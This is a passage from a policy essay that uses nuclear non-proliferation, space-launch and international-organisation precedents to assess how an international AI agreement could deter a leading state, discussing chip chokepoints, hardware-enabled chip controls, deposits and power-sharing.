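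Miller's (2014) doctoral thesis reports this pattern and attributes most of the later fall in new weapons programmes to the threat of sanctions. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of him. South Korea and Taiwan started programmes despite depending heavily on the United States, but they did so before the new laws, when they had less reason to expect sanctions, and they backed down once the threat became serious.

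The Non-Proliferation Treaty also took effect in 1970, and later that decade the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. Miller found a similar pattern after accounting for treaty membership, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may also have made sanctions easier to justify.

In the reviews by Saunders and colleagues, Andrew Coe further objects that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and in effect colluded with the United States. A country that lost American help could not simply get the same help from Moscow, but one that lost American AI today might well get help from Beijing.

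Coe also objects to Miller's view that rewards are less effective than sanctions. Coe argues that American rewards failed to stop France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whatever they did.

### How reactor fuel gave Washington leverage

Most nuclear power stations use light water reactors, which need enriched uranium. A country can enrich its own, but that arouses suspicion because the same equipment can make material for bombs. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reports that 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes at the time, but only 12 made fuel rods for light water reactors. Eleven of the 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its members could restrict access to fuel.

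In the 1970s Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy and planned to replace much of its oil with nuclear power. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials argued for accepting American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half the island's electricity and the United States controlled their fuel. South Korea faced threats from the United States and from Canada, which was due to supply its reactors. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their nuclear weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

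Sweden came to depend on American nuclear supplies almost by accident. It had started its nuclear energy programme partly to make plutonium for bombs, but its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and using that water for weapons would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage such choices.

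Dependence also gave some domestic groups a reason to oppose a weapons programme, as Hirschman's work on trade would suggest. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb, because doing so might disrupt their plans to reprocess fuel.

None of these cases isolates the effect of losing fuel. The United States also threatened to withdraw military protection and foreign aid from Taiwan and South Korea. Miller treats all four countries as easy tests because they were American allies or friends.

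Shared technology also made secret weapons programmes easier to notice. Foreign suppliers visited the sites, inspectors checked them, and spies knew where to look. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries seeking nuclear weapons.

| | Country had a power reactor running or under construction | Country had neither |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 15% | 52% |
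| Assessments that overestimated it | 48% | 15% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the country faced American sanctions | 29% | 9% |

In the exclusion formula's terms, accepting the technology raised the chance of detection (p), the chance of punishment (q) and the value at stake (b). But assessments of countries with reactors were not much more accurate. They mostly erred in the other direction, toward false alarms, which in an AI agreement could mean excluding an innocent member.

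### What an ally's threat needs in order to work

West Germany's leaders wanted a nuclear bomb even though their country had hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons to defend it. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) traces their pursuit of one from 1954 to 1969. Protection alone may not satisfy a threatened country, because it can never be sure that its protector will stay. Miller (2016) notes in *Article Review 50*, a review of Gerzhoy's article, that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

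Gerzhoy argues that to stop an ally's nuclear weapons programme, a protector must threaten to abandon the ally and also promise to stay if it gives up the programme. Whether this works depends on how much the ally relies on the protector's forces. West Germany relied heavily on US forces and eventually gave way.

American promises to West Germany mattered as much as American threats. West German interest in nuclear weapons revived after the Johnson administration dropped a plan for a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships under joint control. Miller finds it unclear how many troops or how much consultation would be enough to reassure an ally. Miller also suggests that West Germany did not foresee the American pressure because the United States had not yet built a reputation for opposing its allies' weapons programmes.

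West Germany could have lost its independence if it had lost American protection during the Cold War. If the only penalty for breaking an AI agreement were losing accounts on a shared model, the threat would be far smaller.

American promises to reward restraint have since become harder to believe. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) lists several governments that limited their weapons programmes and suffered anyway. Iraq dismantled its programmes after the Gulf War of 1991, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader in 2011. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions, although Iran was complying.

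The threat of being cut off may also be weakening. Miller observes in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024) that Russia now dominates the market for civilian reactors and that countries are learning to get round American sanctions. Miller still expects Japan and South Korea to respond to American pressure because they rely on American protection. Iran doesn't rely on that protection, so it has more reason to think it could cope with the pressure.

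### Civilian help that may also lead to weapons

Stafford and Trager treat the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which countries receive peaceful technology in exchange for not building nuclear weapons. That technology could later help them build weapons. Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that even apparently harmless help, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying reactors, makes a country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion in 2014 about the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical aid for producing and processing nuclear fuel.

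Miller disagrees about nuclear power. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. But countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial. After allowing for this, Miller found that their odds of starting a programme were 40 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Industrial countries had seven times the odds of non-industrial ones.

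So few countries have ever started nuclear weapons programmes that Miller's data could miss a real effect. Miller and Fuhrmann also measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements to cooperate, including nuclear power agreements signed by more than 20 countries that never began building a power reactor. Such a country might gain trained scientists without coming to depend on foreign fuel.

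This difference may explain much of the disagreement. After a supplier leaves, a country keeps the knowledge it gained, but its power stations soon need more fuel. In an AI agreement, training and model weights would be like the knowledge, and computing time would be like the fuel.

### Britain builds its own bomb

Britain lost American nuclear cooperation without having broken any agreement. In 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb, and British scientists joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos. A second agreement, in 1944, promised that cooperation would continue after the war. But in August 1946 the McMahon Act banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know about the secret wartime agreements.

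The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American designs and test results, but British scientists kept what they had learned. One of them, William Penney, went on to lead the British bomb project. A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952, a little over six years after the Act.

Britain and the United States resumed limited exchanges of nuclear information in 1948. In return, Britain gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb and let the United States have more of the Belgian Congo's uranium. Talks about closer cooperation collapsed in 1950, after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

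In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made American leaders more eager for allied help. The next month Britain successfully tested a powerful hydrogen bomb. Congress relaxed the law in 1958, and that July the United States and Britain signed an agreement to share nuclear weapons technology.

Britain had become a more useful partner by building what the United States had refused to share. After 1958 it adopted American warhead designs and later bought American Polaris missiles, so it again depended on the United States.

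### Symphonie, Intelsat and the Ariane rocket

European countries began work on the Ariane rocket after the United States attached conditions to launching their satellites. The conditions protected Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought used as a model for its proposed AGI project. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964. The American company Comsat managed Intelsat's satellites and initially held 61 percent of the shares. Other members objected to this dominance, and permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes. Members that wanted separate international satellites had to consult Intelsat to ensure that the new satellites would not do it serious economic harm.

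France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. The two countries planned to launch them on Europa, a rocket that several European governments were jointly developing. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and the governments cancelled it in 1973. The only practical alternative was an American rocket. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie if France and West Germany used it for experiments and did not compete commercially with Intelsat. They accepted, and NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975.

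In July 1973 European ministers also approved a new rocket, Ariane, and France agreed to pay more than 60 percent of the cost. It first flew in December 1979, and by the end of the 1980s it was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites.

The American conditions were only one reason for Ariane. France had launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1965 and wanted a space industry whatever the United States did. But Symphonie gave French officials a strong argument to make to reluctant partners, because it showed that a country without a rocket might need foreign permission to use its own satellites. The conditions protected Intelsat from two experimental satellites, but they also strengthened the case for a European rocket that soon competed with American launchers.

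Europe never lost access to American rockets, so this case shows the effect of restrictive terms more than exclusion. It suggests that if the leading state in an AI pool limited what other members could use its models for, they might start building substitutes long before anyone threatened to expel them.

### India waits 34 years

India is the clearest case of exclusion after a broken promise, though its government denied having broken one. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor and the United States the heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. In May 1974, India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear test and called it a peaceful explosion.

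Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1978 the United States limited nuclear exports to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, which India refused to do. Until the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992, India could still buy from countries with looser rules. When the United States stopped sending fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, France took over the supply with American consent. The United States also waived some of its sanctions on India and Pakistan because it had other priorities in the region, according to Miller.

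Indian engineers finished a reactor that Canada had left half-built, then built more of the same type, which runs on natural uranium rather than enriched fuel. The work was slow, and in 2000 India had less than 3,000 megawatts of nuclear power instead of the 10,000 it had planned. By 2008 its mines could not produce enough uranium, and its reactors were running at roughly half capacity.

India kept its nuclear weapons despite the shortage and tested more of them in May 1998. Pakistan also tested nuclear weapons that month. The United States responded with sanctions, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), that was the last time it had to sanction a partner's government for pursuing nuclear weapons. By late 2001 it had lifted most of these sanctions too.

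Nuclear trade resumed because American policy changed. President George W. Bush wanted a partnership with India as China grew stronger, and American companies hoped to sell India reactors. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule, and the United States and India signed a cooperation agreement. India let inspectors into 14 of its 22 reactors, kept its weapons and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

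The exclusion may have influenced other countries more than it influenced India. The 1974 test led to the American laws that, by Miller's account, deterred dependent states. But other governments could see from the 2008 agreement that a large enough country might eventually regain its access and keep its nuclear weapons.

### The United States gives up benefits by choice

The United States has repeatedly left international organisations that share knowledge. It left UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 1984 and returned in 2003. It left again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced a third departure, which takes effect on 31 December 2026.

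In the years before the second departure, the other members did penalise the United States. American law bars payments to United Nations agencies that admit Palestine as a full member, so the United States stopped paying its UNESCO dues when the agency admitted Palestine in 2011. Under UNESCO's rules, a member that falls too far behind on its dues loses its vote, which happened to the United States in 2013. An automatic rule can therefore penalise a leading state even when the other members need its money. The penalty did not make the United States pay, though. Officials wanted the vote back, but Congress did not change the law for many years.

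The United States seems to have rejoined UNESCO in 2023 more because of China's influence there than for the shared benefits. Biden administration officials argued that China had gained influence during the American absence, including over standards for AI. They also promised to pay the money the United States owed.

The World Health Organization (WHO) offers its members more practical benefits, such as early warnings of outbreaks and samples of flu viruses for making vaccines. Donald Trump announced in 2020 that the United States would withdraw. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal, but Trump ordered another on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the United States left on 22 January 2026. It had been the WHO's largest donor, and the WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

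The United States has begun to sign separate health agreements with individual countries to replace what it gave up, and some of these cover the sharing of samples and data. California joined the WHO's outbreak response network on its own. These substitutes may prove worse, and Americans might notice only in the next pandemic.

Neither UNESCO nor the WHO offers anything as valuable as chips or frontier models, so they are poor comparisons for an AI agreement in that respect. But the US withdrawals from them show that an American government may value the money it saves and the freedom it gains by leaving more than benefits that many experts consider important. In the formula's terms, it may think its b is negative.

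### What brought cooperation back

| State | What it lost or might have lost | Time to build a substitute | What restored or preserved cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and South Korea | Reactors and fuel (threatened) | They did not build one | They gave up their weapons programmes |
| Britain | American weapons research | 6 years to a first bomb | Its own hydrogen bomb and the Soviet threat, after 12 years |
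| France and West Germany | Unrestricted satellite launches | 6 years to Ariane's first flight | They accepted the conditions |
| India | Most nuclear imports | 7 years to finish the half-built reactor, with fuel shortages later | American interest in a partner, after 34 years |
| United States | A seat at UNESCO | It needed none | A change of government and worry about China, after 4½ years the second time |

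Only the dependent states kept their access by giving up weapons. Britain and India regained access when the United States wanted their help. This fits the Kyoto modelling, in which partners preferred to share research with a valuable country even if it refused to cooperate on emissions. The United States also shared some knowledge despite distrust, telling even the Soviet Union about simple warhead locks.

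Britain's six years to its first test were much longer than the four to eight months by which open-weight AI models lag behind the frontier. Suppose that Britain had replaced half of what it had lost by the time of that test. Its erosion rate μ would then have been about 0.11, and at a discount rate of 5 percent, its total loss from permanent exclusion would have been about six times the yearly benefit. For the hypothetical close rival, whose μ was 1, the loss would be slightly less than one year's benefit.

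Much of the difference comes from the materials. Enriching uranium requires building and running a large plant, and developing a rocket requires testing engines, but anyone with enough chips can copy an open-weight model in hours. The nuclear cases are therefore a better guide to losing access to chips, which China also finds hard to make, than to losing access to a model.

The threat of a heavy loss deters a state only if the state can avoid the loss by complying. Britain could not have avoided it, because Congress cut off every country. France and West Germany could have used American rockets indefinitely, but only on American terms. Among the capable states, only India lost access because of its own actions. One country is far too few to show how often such threats fail, especially because India had little reason in 1974 to expect the strict rules that its nuclear test provoked.

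Miller's argument about unseen successes also applies to capable states. Japan and West Germany had the industry to build nuclear weapons but did not build them, so a list of countries that went ahead omits any that a threat may have stopped. Unlike China, however, both countries relied on an ally, the United States, to defend them, so nobody can say how they would have responded to the loss of reactor fuel alone.

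Eventually regaining access would not have reduced Britain's loss by much. With the same μ, a 12-year exclusion causes 86 percent as much loss as a permanent one, because most of the damage comes early. For a government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage within a year or two, even those early losses could come too late to matter.

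## Arrangements that would give a leading state more to lose

Losing access to a shared pool of chips, models and research would hardly deter the United States, because it could replace most of the pool within months, whereas Britain needed years to replace American nuclear cooperation. An agreement might still deter the United States if it would also lose something it could not make at home by defecting, or if the agreement reduced what it could gain by defecting.

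### A rival's restraint

The most valuable thing the United States could lose by breaking an AI agreement is probably China's restraint. If both countries paused work on more powerful models, each would be safer because the other had stopped. If China caught the United States cheating, it would probably resume its own work.

The United States could build or buy a substitute for a shared service, but not for Chinese restraint. China could also withdraw its restraint without other members' votes. In the earlier invented example, shared benefits had to be worth 105 units a year to deter the leading state from a defection worth 5. Now suppose the benefit is a rival's restraint, which erodes at only 0.25 a year, and the rival has a 90 percent chance of withdrawing it after detecting a violation. Restraint worth 2.4 units a year would then be enough.

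However, restraint is harder to observe than a service. A government notices at once if its account on a shared model stops working, but it cannot see whether another government is refraining from training a model. If the rival's restraint were worth 5 units a year, the threat of losing it would deter the leading state only if the rival had at least a 39 percent chance of detecting a violation.

Suspicion alone could also end the restraint. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that has drafted an agreement to halt superintelligence development, warns that a country might join the race if it learned of a forbidden project and was not sure anyone could stop it. The draft therefore provides for inspections within 24 hours when a concern is credible.

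The United States can also slow China down by restricting its access to chips. According to Rhodium Group, many American supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. Controls might achieve this without a treaty. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from six times what Chinese firms can use to 12 times. By 2030 the advantage could be anywhere from five to 17 times, depending on how many chips China makes. An administration that expected a 17-fold advantage would see little reason to make concessions in exchange for Chinese restraint.

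Chinese restraint would also be a weak deterrent if the United States expected to gain a decisive advantage before China could catch up.

### Inputs that the United States cannot make alone

The United States depends on other countries for the chips behind its AI lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict over Taiwan would threaten the American AI industry. According to the MIRI team, TSMC makes the processors in only a couple of plants, and the high-bandwidth memory comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

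These suppliers could do far more damage than exclusion from a compute pool. If the United States got no new chips for a year while the world's AI compute still grew 2.5-fold, the US share would fall from 72 to 29 percent. A Dutch ban on new lithography machines would take longer to hurt, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already had.

Dependence on foreign suppliers raises b in the formula and lowers μ, since a new chip industry takes many years to build. But q, the chance that the suppliers would carry out the threat, is the weak term, because Taiwan relies on American military protection and its chipmakers would lose their biggest market if they cut off the United States.

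The same chokepoints threaten China more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a disruption in Taiwan and a wider separation of the two economies. Insurance Journal (2026) published estimates that a war over Taiwan would reduce GDP in the first year by 11 percent in China and 6.6 percent in the United States. That comparison is less direct because a war would do much more than stop chip supplies.

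Much of this exposure comes from ordinary products such as phones and cars. The other members would have to threaten trade far beyond AI to use it against China, and they would suffer too. In the war estimates, Japan loses 14.7 percent of its GDP and South Korea loses 23 percent.

China also has chokepoints. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, and about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. It also produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Even a 5 percent share can matter, because a factory can stop for lack of one material.

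### What the rare-earth dispute showed about American vulnerability

In 2025 China used these materials to put pressure on the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives the dates of the rare-earth controls, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists some of the American concessions. Fortune (2025) describes other concessions and the export licences China promised.

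| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Had been widening its chip controls |
| April 2025 | Restricted exports of some rare earths | |
| Autumn 2025 | Widened the rare-earth controls and added industrial diamonds and battery technology | Extended export restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies, and planned a 100 percent tariff |
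| November 2025 | Suspended the ban and the new controls for a year, and promised general licences for rare earths | Suspended the ownership rule and some shipping measures for a year, and dropped the planned tariff |
| November 2026 | Extended both suspensions into January 2027 | Restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips |

The Straits Times credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down. China also wanted tariff relief, so both governments had reasons to settle. The United States also gave up fairly little, because the ownership rule was only weeks old and the 100 percent tariff had not started. The dispute is good evidence that a leading state will drop a new measure to get its supplies back, but much weaker evidence that the United States would give up a lead in frontier AI for them.

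In November 2026 Washington restricted rented chips despite the truce. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but a few days later it extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports. A Chinese scholar told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further. China never lifted its ban on supplying the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

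China's leverage therefore seems to limit American policy without controlling it. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from fully enforcing its chip controls.

Using a chokepoint also gives the other side a reason to get rid of it. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* considers a self-sufficient American chip industry unrealistic, but argues that second suppliers, mineral reserves and some new factories could greatly reduce China's leverage. China has responded to American chip controls by building up Huawei and its suppliers. An AI agreement that relied on chokepoints would need to discourage such efforts, or its penalties would weaken every year.

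### Shared custody of data centres and models

Members could build their best model together and store it so that no country could run or copy it alone. They would put the data centres in several countries and encrypt the model's weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips in sealed cases that would encrypt the weights before they left the case, so that only other approved chips could decrypt them.

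For example, five members could each hold part of a key, with any three parts enough to unlock the joint model. A defector could not use the model by itself, which would lower D, and the other four could cut it off immediately and carry on without it. The arrangement would raise b for the United States only if the joint model were better than anything American companies could build alone.

A government could still send soldiers into a data centre on its own territory. Petrie and colleagues propose that the chips erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with the case, or even disable themselves permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. Seizing the data centre might then gain the government little more than buildings and a power supply. But they admit that early versions may have to compromise on security, and the engineers who built the model might live in the country that seized the data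 centre.

Putting American data centres abroad would give other countries something to seize if the United States broke an AI agreement. But those countries might also seize the data centres in a dispute unrelated to AI. American officials who worried about this, or about theft, would want to keep the data centres at home, where they would give other countries no leverage.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading state could irrevocably install its model on another state's sealed chips. The recipient could use the model privately but could not copy or alter it. This would reassure a weaker state that feared being cut off, but the other members could no longer punish that state by taking the model away.

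### Chips that enforce the rules

Sealed chips could also enforce an agreement directly. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a second processor inside each case would control everything entering or leaving the AI chip. It could block a large training run until several governments approved it. The processor might also need new signed software every three months, and would stop the chip from working if none arrived.

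Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which all the main states must sign any change to the rules, so a leading state could not release its own chips from the agreement. Enforcement would not require a vote after a violation, so it would not depend on members who would rather not punish a valuable partner. D would also fall, because the defector's chips would not run the forbidden work.

Under a more drastic arrangement, each bloc could switch off much of the other's compute by refusing to renew the licences for it. The United States would then risk losing the use of chips inside its own borders, which is far more than it could lose from any pool. For the same reason, it would probably refuse to sign. Either country could use the switch against the other during a crisis over Taiwan.

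Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that chip-making states "could of course still gradually exit" by producing ordinary chips again. The exit might not be very gradual, though. If a state's compute grew 2.5-fold a year and all its new chips were unrestricted, those chips would match its restricted compute after about nine months. But fast growth would help at the start of an agreement, because after two years, chips made before it began would provide only 16 percent of total compute.

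Aarne and Petrie suggest making it harder to leave by dividing the supply chain so that no bloc can make advanced chips alone. The MIRI team's draft would require a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own AI clusters. If it raced afterwards, the other states could respond with sanctions and cyberattacks, and eventually seize or disable its hardware. But a leading state that left to race would not want to neutralise its clusters, and using force against the United States or China could start a war.

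A state might instead sabotage the chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed tests on one device in a thousand. If the tests always recognised sabotage, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one bad device if there were 1,000, and a more than 99 percent chance if there were 5,000. But a state that only wanted to steal a model might need just one bad device, which the tests would almost certainly miss.

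Worse, one state might find a flaw that let it remove the restrictions on a huge number of chips at once. It could then refuse to sign the software update that fixed the flaw and become the only state not bound by the rules. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that chips that only verify compliance would probably make an agreement more stable. If one side caught the other cheating, it could respond immediately, without first having to bypass restrictions on its own chips.

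### Deposits and foreign shareholders

Members could deposit money or other valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if they broke the rules. A defector could not reduce this loss by finding substitutes, as it might with shared benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI benefits in negotiations, lists such deposits among the ways to make a promise credible.

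The leading state in the invented example has an 80 percent chance of being caught. If being caught always meant forfeiting the deposit, a deposit of about 6 units would deter the state from a defection worth 5. If being caught led to forfeiture only 20 percent of the time, the deposit would have to be about 31 units. A deposit therefore works best if the third party can release it without asking members who might be afraid to offend a leading state.

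Even certain forfeiture would not be enough to deter a state if the prize were very large. If defecting were worth 100, as in the earlier example of a slightly better chance of winning a race, the deposit would have to be almost 130.

The holder of the deposit must also be out of the leading state's reach, and the leading state must trust it not to take the money without cause. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it had roughly $300 billion of central bank reserves abroad, which Western governments then froze. However, the reserves were not a formal deposit, and Russian leaders may not have expected to lose access to them.

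Under the *open global investment* model, the company or companies building AGI, probably American, would sell shares around the world, including to rival governments. Each country might be limited to 20 percent. The American government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell. The companies would spread their data centres over several countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

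These shares would mostly give the rival more to lose. If China owned 20 percent of the leading American company, it would share in an American success and have less reason to race. But the United States could confiscate those shares, and China would hold no comparable American assets except any data centres on Chinese soil. Confiscation would still frighten other foreign investors and alarm American shareholders, who might lobby against it.

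A foreign government could own a large stake in a company and still have little influence, because the model allows some shares to carry 1,000 votes and others only one. If the government owned 20 percent of the company in one-vote shares and the founders owned 1 percent in 1,000-vote shares, the government would have less than 2 percent of the votes. The model's supporters also accept that China might continue its own AGI project even with a large stake, because the United States could refuse to sell China the most capable systems.

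### Giving rivals a say in decisions

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes *benefit-sharing*, which leaves the balance of power largely unchanged, from *power-sharing*, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the provider. If the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced AI, money and access to models might not be enough, because China would worry that the United States could later break the deal and keep complete control of the technology.

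Power-sharing could give China a say in when the United States trains or releases a new model. Weaker forms include letting China add its own tests for American models or sending it regular reports on their development. These measures would mainly reduce China's gain from defecting, because China would have less to fear from American success. They would restrain the United States only if it could not proceed without China's consent. Votes alone do not ensure that, even where other countries have enough votes to block a decision. Chips that required a Chinese signature before a large training run might ensure it.

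A state that was behind in AI would probably want a guarantee about the overall balance of power. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise, such as not using AI to develop technology that could defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. If the weaker state accepted the narrower promise, it might later face weapons nobody had foreseen, when it was too weak to object. It therefore has a reason to bargain early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

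The most serious problem is that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to break almost any promise and lose little. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of technology that would make a country immune to nuclear attack. In the formula, b would shrink towards zero just as D became largest. Other states might refuse a deal even now if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that the United States would one day be in that position.

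The essay suggests moving in small steps that each side can reverse. China could stop its frontier research but keep its laboratories and staff, so it could restart if the United States cheated. This would protect China at first, but less each year if American research continued, because China would be restarting from further behind. A safer agreement would also stop the United States from getting close to a decisive advantage, which is a much bigger concession than a seat on a committee.

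### A project for the middle powers

Other countries could also build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with considerable AI talent and resources. It argues that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese suppliers, who could restrict their access, or use less AI and fall behind.

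Such a project would give its members a better fallback if they lost access to the best model. If it reduced their lag behind that model from eight months to four, then on the earlier assumptions they would lose only a little over half as much by being cut off. They could then more easily cut ties with the United States if it broke an agreement, and they would fear American retaliation less. But for the same reason, a threat to exclude them would be less likely to keep them compliant.

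It is unclear whether they could afford it. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, on a cluster worth about $21 billion. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion and plans five sites with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. But Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far more than these plans could cover.

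Abecassis and colleagues are also optimistic about recruiting staff. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but many of those who moved to the United States may not want to leave.

The project would still need American-designed chips, which the United States could stop supplying. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan were members, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, memory and materials in return. Each side could then seriously harm the other, which would give the members much more influence over the United States than they would have as customers. But they would have to be willing to risk losing American military protection, which they would still depend on.

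The project would also have to produce better models than open-weight ones. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop the release of open-weight models once they become dangerous enough. A project that waited until then to start might take years to catch up.
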